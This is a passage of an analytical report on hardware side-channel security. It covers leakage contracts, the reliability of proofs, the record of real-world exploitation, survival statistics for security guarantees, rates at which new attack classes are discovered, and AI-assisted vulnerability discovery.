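The documentation of a processor's instructions traditionally defines their results but not what they reveal through timing. Hardware–software leakage contracts add this information. For example, *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide two numbers, or one cycle if the divisor is zero or one. Its contract would state that division may reveal the divisor. Programmers would then avoid dividing by secret values, and the manufacturer would have to ensure that nothing else leaked.

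*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) presents a computer-checked proof that a processor design meets such a contract. The design includes branch prediction, a form of the guessing that made Spectre possible. A program that follows the constant-time rule leaks no secrets on this processor through "known and unknown timing side channels". The paper also connects the proof to a real encryption program.

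This is a much stronger guarantee than a list of defeated attacks, and it should exclude a feature like the one GoFetch exploits. But Lau and colleagues measure time in clock cycles, and Hertzbleed exploits changes in the length of a cycle, which don't affect the number of cycles. Their model also omits power use and physical access. The processor runs one program thread and supports only a small set of instructions.

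No comparable proof seems to exist for a large commercial processor. Reineke explains that manufacturers usually keep these designs secret, so outsiders cannot analyse them formally. Researchers can still test processors against a contract, which can reveal violations but cannot rule them out. The tool in *Speculation at Fault* found the leak from integer division by testing finished chips this way. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests open designs before manufacture.

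### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that an engineer concludes from a proof that a device has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* why a user should not simply adopt that figure. It is the chance of failure if the argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed. The full probability is

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed)

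where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". If the argument has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and the device has a 10 percent chance of failing in that case, then

P(failure) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

The risk is about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the engineer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Halving the chance of a flaw would therefore halve the risk, while a better proof that reduced the claimed risk to zero would barely change it. The same arithmetic applies to proofs offered for AI hardware, which a later section covers.

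Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is one of their examples of a bad model. The designers understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

The models also failed for the virtual machine, the quantum systems and constant-time code. This limits what computer-checked proofs can achieve, since they mostly prevent calculation mistakes. If the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, the model 95 percent and the calculations 99 percent, the argument has about a 6.0 percent chance of being flawed. Perfect calculations would reduce that only to 5.1 percent.

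An obvious objection is that the 5 and 10 percent are themselves guesses. Other guesses give very different answers, even if the claimed risk is still one in a million:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of failure if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |

The objection is right that nobody should quote 0.5 percent as the risk of a real device. But accepting the original figure of one in a million is also a guess, because it assumes that the second term is close to zero. Even the most optimistic row doubles the claimed risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough expert estimates are unavoidable when people have to make a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice.

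Retractions in biomedicine give some indirect evidence for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The share with serious errors is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. But security proofs are a different kind of work, and we cannot estimate their failure rate from the cases in this section because it includes only failures.

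A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, there is a 0.25 percent chance that both are, and the risk in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.025 percent. But a proof about an operating system and a proof about an encryption program are not independent if both assume that the same processor works correctly. An unexpected physical effect in that processor could defeat both.

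## Use by real attackers, and guarantees with no known break

Apart from the Cold War spies, the attackers in the earlier sections were mostly researchers who wanted to publish. A criminal needs an attack that earns more than it costs, and an intelligence agency usually has other ways to get the same information. There are therefore far fewer recorded cases of real use than demonstrations, and many of those cases involve devices whose own users had a reason to attack them.

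### Devices attacked by their owners

In the 1990s, satellite television companies broadcast encrypted channels across Europe and gave each subscriber a smartcard that computed the decryption keys. The cards often shared one secret key, so anyone who extracted it could make any number of counterfeits, whereas breaking a bank card gives access to only one account.

Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), from the same textbook as *Side Channels*, traces the black market in forged pay-TV cards partly to *Star Trek*, which British satellite channels started to encrypt in 1993. German viewers could not buy it legally, so many young engineers and computer science students looked for weaknesses in the system. Some sellers traded openly in Ireland and Canada because neither country had a law against selling forged cards.

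The pirates began with simple attacks, such as blocking the broadcast messages that cancelled a customer's channels. Once the operators stopped these, the pirates opened the chips and read the signals on the internal wiring. By the late 1990s, some were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct whole chips. According to *Side Channels*, pay-television hackers and some government agencies seem to have known by the early 1990s that a card's power use revealed information, several years before Kocher announced his method.

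In a 1996 paper also titled *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn wrote that smartcards were "broken routinely". Anderson added in his later chapter that most real attacks on smartcards started with probing or a side channel on a card bought in a shop, and that almost none used inside information. Smartcards are the clearest case of physical attacks causing large-scale commercial losses.

The first large reported fraud with a cloned smartcard came in early 1995. The card gave Portuguese farmers a rebate on fuel, and colluding petrol stations registered other customers' purchases to bogus cards. The proceeds were reportedly about $30 million. Anderson doesn't explain how the fraudster copied the card, so the fraud may not have involved a physical break.

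Commercial rivals, as well as owners, have attacked game consoles. Sony's PlayStation 2, released in 2000, used a cryptographic exchange to check that memory cards and other accessories were genuine, and competing manufacturers needed several years and millions of dollars to make accessories that passed. Some attackers have had better motives. Sergei Skorobogatov analysed the chip in an insulin pump, using an electron microscope to read its memory, because a charity wanted diabetics to be able to control their own pumps.

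These attackers could buy several samples, ruin some of them and take as long as they liked. They could also use a single success against many devices. Better chips eventually helped television companies reduce their losses, but much of the reduction came from suing and prosecuting pirates.

### Confirmed use by states

Governments have exploited unintended emissions in several cases besides Britain's interception of French embassy traffic from 1960. During the Suez crisis of 1956, British agents used a bugged telephone in the Egyptian embassy to work out the settings of its cipher machine from the sound it made. Soviet ships off Guam listened to American military data. Edward Snowden disclosed that the NSA had spied on foreign embassies by reading computer screens from the glow they cast on their surroundings, a method that Markus Kuhn had published in 2002. In Britain, vans used the stray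 signals from television sets to find households that had not paid the licence fee.

All of these come from *Side Channels*, which also says that the simplest and most widespread electronic eavesdropping uses a planted microphone or malicious software rather than a device's accidental emissions.

### Rowhammer and Spectre in the official records

As of late 2026, official lists and incident reports appear to contain no confirmed criminal or state attack that used Rowhammer or a speculative-execution flaw.

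The main list of flaws that attackers have used in practice is the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, maintained by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It has 1,665 entries, compared with 36 in the European Union's equivalent, according to *KEV catalogs* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. CVELogic, a vulnerability database, marks an Intel remote-management flaw as on the CISA list, but has no such mark for Spectre's first variant (in a record updated in May 2026) or for three related flaws from 2018, one of which affects SGX. The 20 newest entries in a filtered copy of the list that Voidly generated on 18 November 2026 are all software flaws, in products such as firewalls, email gateways and browsers.

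A flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it. *KEVology*, by Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, gives four conditions for entry: a CVE number, a reasonable remedy, exploitation that CISA has observed itself or through trusted reports, and relevance to the US government's civilian interests. BlackLotus, a Windows flaw, stayed off the list because the remedy was too difficult. Rowhammer might fail the same condition on computers where the only remedy is to replace the memory. SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Exploited Vulnerabilities Missing From CISA ‘Must Patch’ List* reports that the security company VulnCheck found more than 40 exploited flaws missing from the list's additions for 2022.

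However, the list can include flaws that require an attacker to already be running a program on the machine, as Spectre does. Beardsley calculated that only 483 of the list's 1,488 entries in January 2026, or 32 percent, gave an attacker immediate entry from outside.

Security companies have found code for these attacks but no victims. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, discussed almost 140 files that a testing organisation had collected within a month of the announcement and believed were mostly demonstrations. SecurityWeek later reported that someone had uploaded Spectre exploits to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and that experts disagreed about whether this increased the danger.

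More direct evidence comes from Cloudflare, which runs many customers' programs side by side on the same servers, where a Spectre attack could be profitable. Researchers used Spectre to make one program on the live service steal a login token from another, at up to 12 bits per second (Jungco, 2026, *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker*). They controlled both programs and had planted the token. At that speed, a 256-bit key would leak in about 21 seconds. Cloudflare has blocked the attack and found no signs of active exploitation over the previous three years. That finding covers only one service and attacks that leave signs the company would recognise.

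### Too expensive, or too quiet to notice

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that these attacks cost more than ordinary hacking, or that they leave no trace.

Attackers have easier options than exploiting physical effects. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was available, close to half of them in business technology. Many software flaws give an attacker control of a machine, which is far more useful than a slow leak of its memory. Even against the UN missions, the NSA used stray signals only where malware failed.

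The FBI made a similar choice in 2016. It had said it could not unlock a dead gunman's iPhone without Apple's help. Within months, Skorobogatov showed that it could be done by copying the phone's memory chip to get around the limit on PIN guesses. The FBI instead paid for a commercial service that, by Anderson's account, exploited a flaw in the phone's start-up code.

In 2019, Joel Reardon and colleagues looked for side-channel use directly, instead of waiting for victims to report it, by examining 88,000 Android apps. More than 12,000 had the means to observe data or communicate through channels they should not have used, but *Side Channels* reports that only 61 of those, about 0.5 percent, did so. App developers are a poor guide to what spies do, though, and these channels did not necessarily all involve a physical effect.

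Secrecy better explains some of the gaps in the espionage record. A radio receiver across the street leaves no trace on the target's computer. The public learned of the French embassy operation and the NSA's screen-reading from insiders, not from victims who had detected them. Spectre is also hard to detect, because it reads data without altering it and the processor does not normally log discarded instructions. Rowhammer is easier to detect, because failed attempts can crash a machine and servers with error correction can record the flipped bits, although an operator may blame faulty memory.

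The number of hidden attacks that would fit the record depends on how easily people notice them. If somebody detects and reports each attack with probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all go unreported is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q*, the chance that an attack comes to light, were 50 percent, five attacks would have only a 3 percent chance of all staying hidden, but if *q* were 1 percent, even 300 attacks would have a 5 percent chance of all staying hidden. Nobody knows *q* for Spectre, so the lack of reports doesn't set a useful upper limit on the number of attacks by careful spies.

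Cost probably explains most of the record for ordinary crime, because stolen money and counterfeit cards tend to surface eventually. Pay-television piracy came to light even when the pirates' methods were secret. For intelligence agencies, both explanations could be true, since an agency with a method that is expensive but hard to detect has good reason to save it for a few targets.

Some defenders already act as if the risk is low. In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, agreed to remove Spectre protections from one layer of graphics software, while protections in the core of the operating system remained. Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) links the removal to a 20 percent gain in performance. The decision adds little evidence about attackers, because both companies are also uncertain about undetected use.

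### Guarantees that have held

Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so most accounts of hardware security leave out the products that resisted them. The best documented of these products is the IBM 4758, a hardware security module that erases its keys if it detects tampering. Banks use such modules to store the keys that protect customers' PINs.

Earlier modules had failed in several ways. A maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Another module had held the same keys for years. When it was switched on, about 90 percent of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. IBM's designers enclosed the 4758's circuits in solid aluminium shielding and wrapped that in a membrane with fine conducting lines. They set the membrane in a chemically similar material, so that someone cutting into the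 module would struggle even to find the lines.

The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the highest US government level for tamper resistance. Anderson and his students tried hard to attack it between 2000 and 2005. "We never figured out how to attack the hardware," he writes in *Tamper Resistance*. They still obtained PINs and keys, because the banking software on most such security modules accepted sequences of permitted commands that together leaked secrets. In 2019, other researchers took over a Gemalto module by exploiting a programming error.

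This record applies only to a few top models, not to security modules in general. Anderson warns that products one level down can sometimes be defeated with a Swiss army knife. In 2018 Skorobogatov reached the live circuits of a small banking device protected by wires set in epoxy, an older design related to the 4758's barrier. The best modules are awkward for outsiders to test, partly because they destroy their keys if they get too cold. Aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, and some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay arrived dead.

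A one-way optical link, or data diode, has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, with nothing to send light back. Companies have sold such links since roughly the 1990s. There seems to be no published physical break, but also no published account of a sustained independent attempt to find one, like the Cambridge work on the 4758. The guarantee covers only the fibre, not radio signals, sound or a second cable that somebody installs for convenience.

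Governments have put cipher equipment in shielded rooms in vulnerable embassies since about the 1960s. The physics of shielding is well understood, and official testers both listen passively and inject signals that imitate malicious software trying to create a covert channel. Outsiders have had little chance to check the results, because NATO's current emission standard is classified.

The failures described in *Side Channels* mostly involved people. Anderson expects cleaners working for a hostile secret police to loosen the seals on shielded equipment. The United States had to abandon a new embassy building in Moscow after finding large numbers of microphones in its structure. Russian agents reportedly hacked the phones that officials carried to listen to conversations in secure rooms without electromagnetic shielding. But a room can also leak through a physical effect its designers didn't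 plan for. For example, ventilation panels that block radio let sound through.

| Guarantee | In use | Testing by outsiders | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IBM 4758 and its successors resist physical tampering | Since about 2000 | Serious attempts from 2000 to 2005 | Software |
| One-way optical links carry no data back | Since roughly the 1990s | Little published | No published physical break |
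| Shielded rooms keep signals in | Since about the 1960s | Very little | Mostly people and construction |

### Why untested survivors count for little

Suppose researchers break three products after four, six and eight years. That is three breaks in 18 product-years, or about 17 percent a year. Adding seven similar products that each withstood equally determined attacks for 20 years raises the total to 158 product-years and lowers the rate to about 2 percent. Leaving out the survivors would therefore exaggerate the risk about ninefold. But if nobody had tried to break those seven, their 140 product-years would be almost no evidence of how well they resist attack.

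A device with a good reputation for security still needs to be tested. Anderson and Kuhn describe attacks on a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure one generally available.

Even a well-designed product may stay secure only until somebody tries a new instrument. In 2001 Anderson advised the manufacturer Actel on a chip with defences against all the attacks its designers knew about. About eight years later, Skorobogatov recovered the chip's secret key from the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. Engineers already used that light to find faults in chips, and his sensor was a model sold to amateur astronomers.

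## Estimating how often and how fast guarantees break

Nobody appears to have published a general rate at which physical effects break security guarantees. The closest estimates cover either a single product or ordinary software, and they measure different things.

### What published estimates have counted

*Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023), written for developers considering relying on SGX, describes four attacks from 2018 to 2022 that broke SGX itself rather than badly written programs inside it. Three of them (Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak) let an attacker forge attestations. The analysis recommends against placing much trust in any TEE until such flaws appear only about once every three years.

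Three flaws in the five years from 2018 to 2022 average one every 20 months. Counting from SGX's launch in 2015 gives one every 32 months, which almost passes the test. The later start seems fairer, because by 2018 researchers had learned how to attack SGX. TEEs as a group still fail the test, since TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior all defeated attestation within about 14 months in 2025 and 2026. However, the first two require access to the hardware, and according to the analysis, no TEE can withstand a well-funded attacker with that access.

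It also advises developers to assume that a publicised flaw could leave SGX vulnerable for 6 to 12 months. At one flaw every 20 months, SGX would be vulnerable to a publicly known flaw 30 to 60 percent of the time. For someone who needs continuous protection, that share matters more than the number of breaks.

Software flaws are easier to date because developers keep a record of every change to their code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long 5,436 flaws in 11 open-source projects lasted, from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The mean was 1,501 days (4.1 years) and the median 1,078 days (3.0 years). Projects ranged from about two years for the Chromium browser to about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL.

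The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw's age is little help in predicting how much longer it will last. The chance that somebody fixes a flaw in the next year is about 22 percent, whether the flaw is one year old or ten. These data give little support to the common assumption that old code is safe because any serious flaw would have been found by now.

Other studies measure different intervals. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimates that flaws go undetected for about four years, but cautions that its method probably overestimates. It also cites a RAND finding that flaws known only to the hackers who can exploit them typically stay undetected for five years. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) finds that developers take a median of 34 days to create a patch. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) reviews an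 Android study in which the more severe flaws lasted longer.

All the lifetimes measured in years leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the true averages are longer.

### A count of new classes

The following count is original to this report. It covers the 41 years from 1986, the year after van Eck's paper, through 2026, and includes nine new classes.

| New class | Public since | In the strict count | Reason for exclusion |
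|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 1995 | Yes | |
| Induced faults | 1996 | Yes | |
| Power use | 1998 | Yes | |
| Keyboard sounds | 2004 | No | Printer noise was already a public example |
| Memory that outlasts its power | 2008 | Yes | |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | No | It is a kind of fault injection |
| Speculative execution | 2018 | No | It involves no unexpected physics |
| Light into microphones | 2019 | Yes | |
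| Frequency scaling | 2022 | No | It combines power and timing leaks |

Nine classes in 41 years is 0.22 a year, or one every four and a half years. If discoveries are independent and their average rate is steady, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the formula for an exact 95 percent interval, which for a count of nine runs from 4.1 to 17.1. If the true average over the 41 years were below 4.1, there would be less than a 2.5 percent chance of nine or more discoveries. If it were above 17.1, there would be less than a 2.5 percent chance of nine or fewer. Dividing by 41 gives a range of about 0.10 to 0.42 classes a year.

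At a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one new class in *t* years is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Over ten years, the probability is about 89 percent, with a range of 63 to 98 percent. A designer whose product will be in use for a decade should therefore expect someone to publish a kind of attack not on the current list of threats.

The rate has been fairly steady. One class became public in 1986–1995, three in 1996–2005, two in 2006–2015 and three in the 11 years since. No new class has appeared in the past four years, but a gap that long has a 42 percent chance at this rate, so it does not indicate a slowdown.

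### The risk to a particular system

Most new classes don't affect most devices. A bank card, which has no keyboard or microphone, is mainly exposed to three of the nine classes: timing, faults and power analysis. A cloud server whose customers can only send it programs is exposed to four: timing, Rowhammer, speculative execution and frequency scaling. A one-way optical link may not be exposed to any.

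If a third of classes affect a given system, its chance of facing at least one within ten years is about 52 percent. Uncertainty in the overall rate gives a range of 28 to 75 percent, but that range treats the one-third share as certain. Using only the three classes that affect a bank card gives the same 52 percent, with a much wider range of 14 to 88 percent.

Even that range assumes a steady rate, but the bank card's three classes all appeared between 1995 and 1998. A card manufacturer could reasonably argue that the obvious effects were found early and that the figure for the next ten years should be lower than 52 percent. The figure also leaves out variants such as EUCLEAK, which have been the bigger problem for security chips since 1998.

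### Stricter and looser counts

The strict count includes only unexpected physical effects that are not forms of an earlier class, which leaves five. A looser count includes any physical or microarchitectural route that no earlier public attack had used. It adds eight to the original nine: printer noise, the light from indicators and screens, shared caches, the whine of computer components, the light that transistors emit, bright light that blinds photon detectors, voltage changes made by software, and the prefetching that GoFetch exploits.

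| Count | Classes | Rate a year (95% interval) | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.28) | 70% (33% to 94%) |
| Main | 9 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 89% (63% to 98%) |
| Loose | 17 | 0.41 (0.24 to 0.66) | 98% (91% to over 99%) |

The definition changes the rate by more than a factor of three but hardly changes the risk to a particular system. Splitting classes more finely raises the count, but each narrower class affects fewer devices, so a smaller share of the classes applies to each device. The bank card is exposed to three classes under the strict and main counts, and its ten-year risk is 52 percent under each. Under the loose count, which includes transistor light, it is exposed to four classes and the risk is 62 percent.

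None of these classes depended on physics that was new to science. But zero cases in 41 years is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent a year, which would mean an even chance of one in the next decade. Evidence for a much lower rate has to come from how well physicists understand ordinary electronics.

### How long guarantees last

The table below lists the guarantees whose start can be dated at least roughly. It includes breaks by variants, which the count of classes does not. The last column shows the result of the simulation test that separates Rowhammer from Spectre. The SEV-SNP and TDX rows refer to CacheWarp and TDXdown, two attacks in which the host computer's software undermined a protected virtual machine.

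| Guarantee | In use since | First public break | Years | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction stops Rowhammer on NVIDIA workstation cards | 2025 | 2026 | 1 | Yes |
| TDX protects virtual machines from the host | 2023 | 2024 | 1 | No |
| SEV-SNP protects virtual machines from the host | 2021 | 2023 | 2 | No |
| SGX protects programs from the host | 2015 | 2018 | 3 | No |
| Safe RET clears predictions in time | 2023 | 2026 | 3 | No |
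| DDR5's protections stop Rowhammer | About 2021 | 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| Rows in newer memory chips do not disturb each other | 2010 | 2014 | 4 | Yes |
| Error correction stops Rowhammer on servers | 2014 | 2019 | 5 | Yes |
| DDR4's targeted refresh stops Rowhammer | About 2014 | 2018 or 2020 | About 5 | Yes |
| Loongson's 3A5000 keeps cached data apart | 2021 | 2026 | 5 | No |
| eIBRS separates predictions by privilege | 2018 | 2025 | 6.5 | No |
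| AMD's Zen keeps division results private | 2017 | 2026 | 9 | No |
| Intel's version of the constant-time rule hides secrets | 2005 | 2016 | 11 | No |
| Infineon's library hides signing keys | 2010 | 2024 | 14 | Yes |
| The strict constant-time rule hides secrets | About 2005 | 2022 | About 17 | Yes |
| Intel processors protect the operating system's memory | 1995 | 2018 | 22 | No |
| Per-row counting stops Rowhammer | 2024 | None known | Over 2 | |
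| The IBM 4758 and its successors resist tampering | About 2000 | None known | Over 26 | |
| One-way optical links carry nothing back | 1990s | None known | About 30 or more | |

Ten of the 16 broken guarantees lasted about five years or less, and the average was seven. The median lifetime was five years, both for guarantees broken using a physical effect and for the others. This median excludes guarantees that have not been broken, so it is not an estimate of how long a typical guarantee lasts.

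Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They may know that a patient survived for at least two years, but not how much longer the patient will live. Leaving those patients out, or treating them as if they had died on the trial's last day, would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Statisticians call these incomplete observations censored, and they count each patient for the time that patient was observed.

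A survival curve does this by multiplying together the shares of guarantees that survive each age at which any fail, counting only those still under observation. Here 19 guarantees start, and two fail after one year, so the curve falls to 17/19, or 89 percent. One of the remaining 17 fails after two years, and the curve falls to 84 percent. Per-row counting then drops out, because nobody has observed it for more than two years. Three of the remaining 15 fail after three years, and the curve falls to 84 × 12/15, or 67 percent.

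The survival curve is at 34 percent after ten years, so about two-thirds of these guarantees would fail within a decade. Leaving out the three survivors would raise that share to three-quarters. The difference is small only because few survivors are documented well enough to include. Adding 20 equally well-tested products that each lasted ten years would cut the ten-year failure rate from 66 to 31 percent. Nobody knows how many such products exist, so the table can't show the failure rate of hardware in general.

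The ten-year figure depends on which years count as observation. It rises to 72 percent if we count only the five years in which outsiders seriously attacked the 4758, and no years for the one-way links, which have been little tested.

The apparent trend towards faster breaks is also partly due to recent defences having had less time to fail. A defence introduced in 2023 could have entered the table as broken only if it failed within three years, whereas one from 1995 had time to last 22. The best correction is to include recent defences that have held, but analysts often leave these out. For example, sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis*, a program for studying certified products, omits from one chart the certificates that have no expiry date yet, which it describes as mostly new. That is reasonable for comparing flaws with expiry dates, but it would bias an estimate of survival.

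### What a clean record can prove

A vendor may point out that nobody has broken its product. The rule of three shows how much that is worth. If the true rate is λ breaks a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5 percent when λ*T* is about 3, so with 95 percent confidence the rate is no higher than

3 / *T*

The five years of serious attacks on the 4758 therefore rule out only rates above 60 percent a year. Even if all 26 years counted, the limit would be about 12 percent. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1 percent a year, a vendor would need about 300 system-years without a break, such as 30 comparable products that skilled people had each attacked for ten years. A single break during that time would raise the requirement to about 470 system-years.

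A million identical chips in use for one year are closer to one system-year than to a million, because anyone who breaks one has usually broken them all. They may, however, have attracted more attention than a single chip would.

Safety engineers reached similar limits decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how to show that a complex system almost never fails. They considered testing, projections from past failures and repairs, mathematical models of the system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these allowed stronger claims than any one alone, but not strong enough for the most demanding requirements. Looking back 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they explained that the doubt was more often about whether a product could be shown to meet its requirement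 than about whether it could meet it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international safety standard highly recommends statistical testing at its top level but recognises that demonstrating such reliability this way is hard.

Repairs make failure rates even harder to estimate. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses takes 4,603 consecutive uses without a failure. If the system fails during testing and engineers fix the cause, strictly they have to start again, because the repaired system is not the one they tested. Processor vendors constantly face this problem because each update or new generation changes the product. A vendor can reuse some of the old evidence, but it has to argue that the change did not matter.

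Attackers also look for ways to make hardware fail. Tests on typical inputs can estimate how often a system fails by accident, but an attacker needs only one rare input that causes a failure and can repeat it at will.

Past survival can also give a rough forecast. Someone with no idea of a product's break rate could treat all rates as equally plausible at the start. After *T* years without a break, the chance of another *t* years is then

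*T* / (*T* + *t*)

Per-row counting has lasted two years. If we start by giving high break rates as much weight as low ones, it has an even chance of lasting two more years and about a 17 percent chance of lasting ten more. That starting assumption is pessimistic, and an engineer who understands why counting works could reasonably be more optimistic because of that understanding, rather than because of the two-year record.

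### Biases in the estimates

Secrecy makes guarantees look more durable than they are, by 42 years in the case of stray radio signals and at least two years in the case of Rowhammer. It affects the rate of new classes less, because a constant delay leaves the spacing between discoveries unchanged. The number of classes that are secret at any time is roughly the rate multiplied by the average delay. At 0.22 classes a year, about one class is secret if the average delay is five years, and four or five are secret if it is 20 years.

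Some classes may never become public. Censors removed three of the eight kinds of leak from NSA's history of TEMPEST. If the record since 1986 were missing the same share, the true count would be about 14, or 0.35 a year, and the ten-year chance of a new class would be about 97 percent. This adjustment has a weak basis, since it relies on three headings in one old article, but it shows that secrecy need not change the main figure much.

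Publication incentives mostly inflate the apparent failure rate instead, because papers rarely report products that resisted an attack. The calculation above, which added 20 hypothetical survivors, suggests that this omission could double the apparent ten-year rate. Researchers also gain attention by presenting a variant as new, which inflates loose counts more than strict ones. Vendors have the opposite incentive and may not disclose flaws they find themselves.

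The nine classes are also the famous ones. A search of every conference for obscure leaks would find more, probably closer to the 17 of the loose count. Starting the window in 1995, with Kocher's announcement, would have a smaller effect, raising the rate from 0.22 to 0.28 a year. Fame probably biases the time-to-break table more than the count, because people are more likely to remember a guarantee that broke than one that held.

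Dependence between cases makes the estimates less certain but does not push them up or down. Paul Kocher helped to discover three of the nine classes, and one discovery often prompts another. Many researchers thought Meltdown was a one-off until Foreshadow, a related attack, was discovered. If the nine classes carry only as much information as five independent discoveries, the interval widens from 0.10–0.42 to about 0.07–0.51 a year, and the lower end of the ten-year chance falls from 63 to 51 percent.

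The hardest bias to correct is the change in search effort. In 1990 hardly any academics were looking for physical leaks, and now whole research groups work only on them. If discoveries rose in proportion to effort, the historical average would understate the future rate. Doubling the rate would raise the risk to a given system over ten years from 52 to 77 percent. However, the number of new classes per decade has stayed roughly level while the field has grown greatly. New classes may be getting harder to find, or may depend on occasional insights that don't come faster with more researchers. Variants seem to respond to effort much more directly. The software studies that Alexopoulos and colleagues review are consistent with this. Discovery rates in software may not be falling, and where they do fall, the reason may be less searching rather than fewer remaining flaws.

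### Whether AI is speeding up the search

AI is clearly speeding up the search for software flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a single automated run that validated 948 flaws in Linux, each of which would let an ordinary user gain more control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, and also produced patches. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed, which would leave more than 600 that were not.

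AI models are also finding flaws that people had missed for many years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes an error in code that many manufacturers use to start their computers. Google's system found it in May 2026, and a model at Anthropic found it independently in early September. Researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in the same software package in January 2024 without reporting this one. The flaw went 18 years without a reported discovery, then was found twice within about four months. Several teams similarly found Meltdown at almost the same time, and in both cases search methods had changed more than the flaw had.

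Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker on the network get past Secure Boot, which is supposed to stop a computer from starting unapproved software. The cause was a miscalculated length in a program, so the flaw doesn't count as a physical break, even though it looks to the owner like a broken hardware guarantee. The paper warns that the fix could take months to reach the machines that need it.

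Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers, an earlier form of automation that bombards software with unusual inputs, did not significantly reduce the lifetimes of memory-related flaws. Fuzzers may still have helped, because a tool that uncovers a backlog of old flaws raises the average age of the flaws people fix, so lifetimes can grow while security improves. The effect of AI may look similar for several years.

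Side channels fall between software and physics, and AI has found many variants of them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used a language model to propose ways an ordinary iPhone app could learn what the user was doing elsewhere, then tested each proposal. They found 39 previously unreported sources of information across 24 system interfaces. Their system identified which of 100 apps was open with 95 percent accuracy without using any source reported in earlier iPhone studies, so blocking the known leaks would have done little to stop it. They studied only information the operating system gives to apps, not power use, electromagnetic signals or other physical channels, which would need different measurements and checks.

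AI can also do some of the routine laboratory work. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to work out how processors behave internally by designing, running and interpreting experiments on them. This normally takes an expert a lot of work for each processor. On one commercial chip, the agents were given 16 questions about the mechanisms behind known Spectre attacks. They answered 81.3 percent correctly on the first try, and for 15 of the questions at least one of five attempts was right. In early tests, the agent that interpreted the results sometimes settled on an explanation without checking the alternatives, so the researchers added a step that forced it to check them. Faster measurement should help people find variants of known attacks, but this work did not produce a new class of attack.

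None of these searches found an unexpected physical effect, and searching for such effects is harder to automate for practical reasons. An AI model can read a program's entire source code and test thousands of ideas a day on ordinary computers. Discovering that light moves a microphone requires a microphone, a laser and a reason to try. Simulations don't solve this problem, because they contain only the effects their designers thought of. An opinion article from August 2026, TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, also argues that hardware flaws still require specialist expertise.

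The historical pattern gives some reason to expect this to change. Most surprises came from effects that specialists in another field already understood but nobody had connected to security. A language model trained on the literature of both fields could plausibly suggest many such connections, and researchers could test the best ones in the laboratory. If that made new classes appear five times as often, the chance that one reaches a given system within ten years would rise from 52 to 97 percent.

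Faster discovery would also help defenders less with hardware than with software. Maintainers can send 948 patches to existing Linux computers, but the owner of a vulnerable memory chip usually has to replace it, slow it down or accept the risk.

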